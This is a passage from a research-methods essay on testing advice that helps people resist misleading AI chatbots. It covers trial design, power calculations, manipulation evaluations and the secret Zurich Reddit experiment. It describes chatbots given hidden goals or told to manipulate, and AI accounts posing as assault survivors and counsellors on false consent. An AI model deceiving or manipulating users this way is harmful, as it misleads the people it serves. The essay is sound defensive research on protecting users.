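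Participants also couldn't leave as freely as ordinary users can. They had to stay for two rounds in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and for three exchanges in Orchinik and Rand's, so neither experiment could test whether a warning makes people leave at once, which might be its most useful effect.

Hardly any trial of advice included an AI that was right. Fan and colleagues came close, because one of their chatbots raised money for a real charity while another just tried to get money. But declining to give to charity isn't a mistake, so lower donations couldn't show that the tutorial had harmed anyone's judgment.

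### A trial with four groups

A better trial would use questions that have known answers but that most people are unsure about. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In a pilot test, 90 students got 47% of them right.

Participants first rate how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly gives each person either the advice or a neutral text of the same length, such as tips on saving a conversation. It also randomly assigns each person to a misleading chatbot, which argues for the false answer, or an accurate one, which argues for the true answer. Both chatbots should run on the same model, write equally long replies and argue equally hard. After the conversation, participants rate the claim again.

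This produces four groups, and one formula combines their results into a score for selective resistance:

S = (M0 − M1) − (A0 − A1)

M is the average shift towards the misleading AI's position, and A is the average shift towards the accurate AI's position. The 0 means without advice, and the 1 means with it. The first bracket measures how much misleading persuasion the advice prevented, and the second measures how much accurate persuasion it prevented. The next table applies the formula to three invented pieces of advice.

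| Advice (invented figures) | M0 | M1 | A0 | A1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Y | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Z | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 | −2 |

Advice X is selective. Advice Y only makes people harder to persuade, and advice Z backfires by helping the misleading AI.

Advice with a positive S isn't always worth giving. Advice X prevents six points of misleading persuasion and two points of accurate persuasion. If a user's chatbot misleads them in one conversation out of five, the average result is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.4, so the user is slightly worse off. Advice X helps on average only if more than a quarter of the conversations are misleading, assuming that a point of misleading persuasion matters as much as a point of accurate persuasion. Researchers should therefore publish both brackets as well as S.

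The score is also misleading if the two chatbots aren't equally persuasive to begin with. Suppose that without advice the misleading AI moves people 16 points and the accurate one moves them 8. Advice that halves both shifts would give an S of 4, although it only made people more suspicious of both.

Starting confidence can cause such an imbalance. In the first conversations of two experiments by Jones and colleagues, on questions that students had felt sure about, the AI persuaded 84% of the participants who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions that students had felt least sure about, being right gave it no detectable advantage. A pilot study should therefore look for claims on which the two chatbots start out about equally persuasive.

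A fifth group could talk with an AI about an unrelated topic. In one of their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had a comparison group discuss the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. S doesn't require this group, but without it researchers can't tell how much of the shift came from persuasion.

### How many people it would need

Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the trial would detect a real effect of a chosen size four times out of five, and would report an effect one time in twenty if there were none. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a simple comparison between people with and without advice, the number needed in each group is:

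n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. S combines four averages, each with its own random error, so the number needed in each group doubles to about 31.4 / S², where S is also measured in standard deviations.

| What the trial should detect | Size | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of advice on one kind of chatbot | d = 0.25 | About 250 | 500 |
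| Effect of advice on one kind of chatbot | d = 0.15 | About 700 | 1,400 |
| Selective resistance | S = 0.25 | About 500 | 2,000 |
| Selective resistance | S = 0.16 | About 1,200 | 4,900 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found an effect of 0.25 when they revealed the chatbot's instructions. A new warning could match that result and still have a much smaller S, because S also falls if the warning makes people resist accurate persuasion. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 4 points for advice X equal 0.16 standard deviations, and the trial needs nearly 5,000 people.

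Researchers can reduce these numbers by taking each person's starting opinion into account. When planning their study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that starting opinions would explain 45% of the variation in final ones. If so, about 275 people per group would be enough to detect an S of 0.25.

### Coming back week after week

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template for testing repeated exposure. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults talked with an AI once a week for four weeks, for a total of 3,080 conversations. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and the same model, one of four from different companies. Every conversation had ten turns. Afterwards, people rated how firmly they still held their original view and how much the conversation had changed it.

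In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that people's convictions remained fairly stable over the four weeks. The study can't support a claim as strong as its title, because it had no comparison group without an AI and relied on people's own judgments of how much their opinions had changed, which are unreliable. The chatbots' instructions were to point out fallacies, keep replies short and stop users from changing the subject, not to win them over to a particular position.

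The chat page also showed everyone cards encouraging them to ask for details, give counterarguments and question the AI's certainty. The cards come close to advising people to argue back, but because everyone saw them, the study can't show whether they helped.

The weekly schedule is still worth copying, but such a trial can lose many participants. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. At that rate, a trial that needed 2,000 people at the end would have to register nearly 7,000.

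*Talk2AI* could improve its comparison groups by adopting those in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Participants assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks.

A test with only one conversation can miss changes in how people feel about a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found the chatbot more competent and felt closer to it as the sessions went on. Familiarity didn't make people better judges of an AI in an experiment by Jones and colleagues. Students had five conversations with an AI that was either right in all of the first four or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that students had been 95% sure of on average.

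When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right talked 67% of them out of their answer, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the two earlier experiments, the instructions told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Even so, without feedback, an AI that had already given four wrong answers won over 89% of students on a question they were unsure about.

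A trial of advice shouldn't reveal the right answers between sessions, because in ordinary use people seldom learn them that soon. It should also include a chatbot that is accurate for three weeks and misleading in the fourth. This would test whether the advice still works after the AI has earned people's trust, when they probably need the advice most.

### A persuader that has read the advice

To test advice against an AI that can adapt, researchers could give half of the chatbots the exact text their participants had read, whether or not it was the advice. A misleading chatbot might then say it agrees that people should ask about motives, and give a reassuring account of its own motives. If advice works only when the chatbot doesn't know about it, the benefit may disappear once the advice becomes popular. The accurate chatbots should have the same information, so that S remains a fair comparison.

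This doubles the number of groups, so it makes sense to try it only with advice that has already passed the simpler test.

Participants should be free to close the chat at any time without losing pay. Researchers should still ask those who leave for their final opinion, because leaving may mean that the advice worked, and there is no way to tell without that answer. The chatbot should also be able to message participants the next day, as a persistent persuader might, so that researchers can record who returns.

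### What people do as well as what they say

Google DeepMind's evaluation of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, is a good example of how to measure behaviour. Its 10,101 participants, from three countries, considered public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read biased information cards, while others talked with an AI that had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to manipulate them.

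Afterwards, participants could give part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra bonus, or give up bonus money for a supplement trial. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, which participants learned only at the end. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side switched, and how many of all participants committed money.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
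|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investments: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: switched preference | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed many opinions about policy, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. A trial that tested advice only with opinion ratings might therefore exaggerate its effect on people's decisions. Donations were also an imperfect measure of persuasion because the campaign group always matched the view each person ended up with, so someone who had completely resisted the AI could still donate to the other side. A trial of advice should name the recipient before the conversation starts and actually send it the money.

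Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often an AI manipulates (propensity) from how well it succeeds (efficacy). In conversations about policy, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the AI was told to manipulate, but persuasion did not increase significantly. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the AI maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a company could remove its chatbot's most obvious pressure tactics without making it less persuasive.

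Propensity is also hard to measure. A second AI did the counting, and it was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones.

Results from one country may not apply in another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a warning that works in Britain needs to be tested separately in India.

The evaluation didn't test any advice. A trial of advice should also measure how confident people are in their final answer, because advice can leave them more confident in a wrong one. It should measure anger at the chatbot separately from anger at the advice, since the first may protect people and the second may make them ignore the adviser.

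Following up months later is difficult because researchers shouldn't leave people with a false belief for that long. They could instead vary the delay between the advice and the first conversation. Some people would talk with the chatbot the same day and others a month later, and everyone would learn the truth right after talking with it.

### Results that could mislead

Participants who have just read a warning can guess that they are supposed to resist. Researchers could instead include the advice among several tips about using AI, present them some days before the conversation, and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Using S also reduces the problem somewhat, because someone who resists every chatbot to please the researchers lowers both M1 and A1, and the two reductions largely cancel out.

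Unequal dropout can look like an effect of the advice. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people who got no warning didn't finish, compared with 11.6% of those who got the most specific warning. The difference wasn't quite statistically significant. But if the extra people who left would have shifted 50 points more than everyone else, the warned group's average shift would have been almost two points higher, which is about the size of the warnings' average effect. That assumption is extreme, and leaving out this warning barely changed the overall result. Researchers should routinely make this kind of worst-case calculation, and should still ask people who stop early for their final answers.

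Researchers should use the neutral conversation as a baseline when they calculate the percentage by which advice reduces persuasion. Suppose people shift 8 points without advice, 5 points with it, and 2 points after a neutral conversation about cats. Persuasion then caused 6 points of the shift without advice, and advice removed 3 of them, or 50%. Dividing 3 by 8 would give 38%, because the 8 points include the 2-point baseline. Researchers should also calculate one percentage from the overall averages, with a margin of error.

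A trial may find no significant difference because it was too small, even if the advice works. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is too small to matter. They first choose a limit, then check whether the whole range of plausible effects lies within it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 3.7 points in either direction for their AI label. The range ran from −2.0 to 2.1, so they could conclude that the label made no important difference.

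Claiming that a warning leaves accurate persuasion intact requires the same test. With a limit of 0.15 standard deviations, the test needs about 760 people per group for 80% power, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for starting opinions.

### Can simulated people take part?

Language models are poor substitutes for human participants when the question is how people change their minds, although using them costs far less and misleads nobody. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 British adults rate their views on three topics before and after reading comments from the online forum Reddit. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion.

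The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too many of them neutral opinions. Without the real people's starting opinions, none of the models could predict their final opinions.

Simulations may be worst at reproducing the behaviour that matters most here, which is leaving the conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers went on deliberating 75% of the time, while real customers did so 45% of the time. Advice to leave would be almost impossible to test on simulated customers like these.

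*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that making simulated answers look more realistic could make estimates of an experiment's effect less accurate. In simulated conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies, about twice as often as with real people.

Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a trial than for replacing one. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses groups of 50 simulated participants to check whether people from different backgrounds might understand a question differently. Researchers could find a confusing warning this way before showing it to thousands of people, but they would still need to test the warning on real people to find out whether it works.

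### Consent and the Zurich experiment

A trial with a misleading AI has to deceive some participants. Researchers can get natural behaviour by not telling people they are in a trial, as a University of Zurich team did on Reddit. The Decoder reported that AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

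The forum's users had not agreed to any of this, but the researchers told the AI that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", as quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers argued that studying AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

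The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the principal investigator had received a warning by the time the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, but that the university stood by its approval of the study. The team decided not to publish its results. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

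Researchers can deceive people about details without hiding the whole experiment. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation. At the end, participants received a list of every question with its correct answer. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood what was false.

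A consent form that mentions deception is itself a mild warning. Because everyone in the trial reads it, the advice may look less useful than it would be in ordinary life, but being honest with participants justifies this effect on the results. A trial lasting several weeks should also avoid falsehoods that people might act on before the researchers explain the deception, such as claims about their medicines or savings, and should let participants leave and get the explanation at any time.

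### Which results would count against each tactic?

Before the trial, researchers should write down what results would persuade them that a tactic doesn't work. Otherwise, its supporters can point to any measure that improved.

| Tactic | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Warning about an AI's motives | It reduces accurate persuasion as much as misleading persuasion. |
| Practising on weakened arguments | The protection disappears once the chatbot answers the rehearsed rebuttal. |
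| Lessons about how AI works | People reject more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong. |
| Alerts during the conversation | Alerts at random moments work equally well. |
| Arguing in the chat | People move further towards a misleading AI, or become surer of a false answer, than people without advice. |
| Writing objections down first | A two-minute pause without writing works equally well. |
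| Closing the app without a goodbye | People spend just as much time on it over the following week. |
| Waiting before a purchase | People buy the same unsuitable products a few days later. |
| Asking a second AI | People accept misleading advice as often as those who ask the first AI again. |
| Gentle wording | People feel less pushed but follow the advice no more often. |

Some of these results would change a tactic rather than rule it out. For instance, if random alerts worked, interruptions would still be useful, but software to detect manipulation would be unnecessary.

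Testing ten tactics separately, with 500 people in each of four groups, would take 20,000 people. If the tactics shared the two groups without advice, 11,000 would be enough. But even if none of the tactics had any effect, separate tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of making at least one look effective or harmful. The researchers would need a stricter threshold, which requires more people, or a second trial of any tactic that seemed to work.
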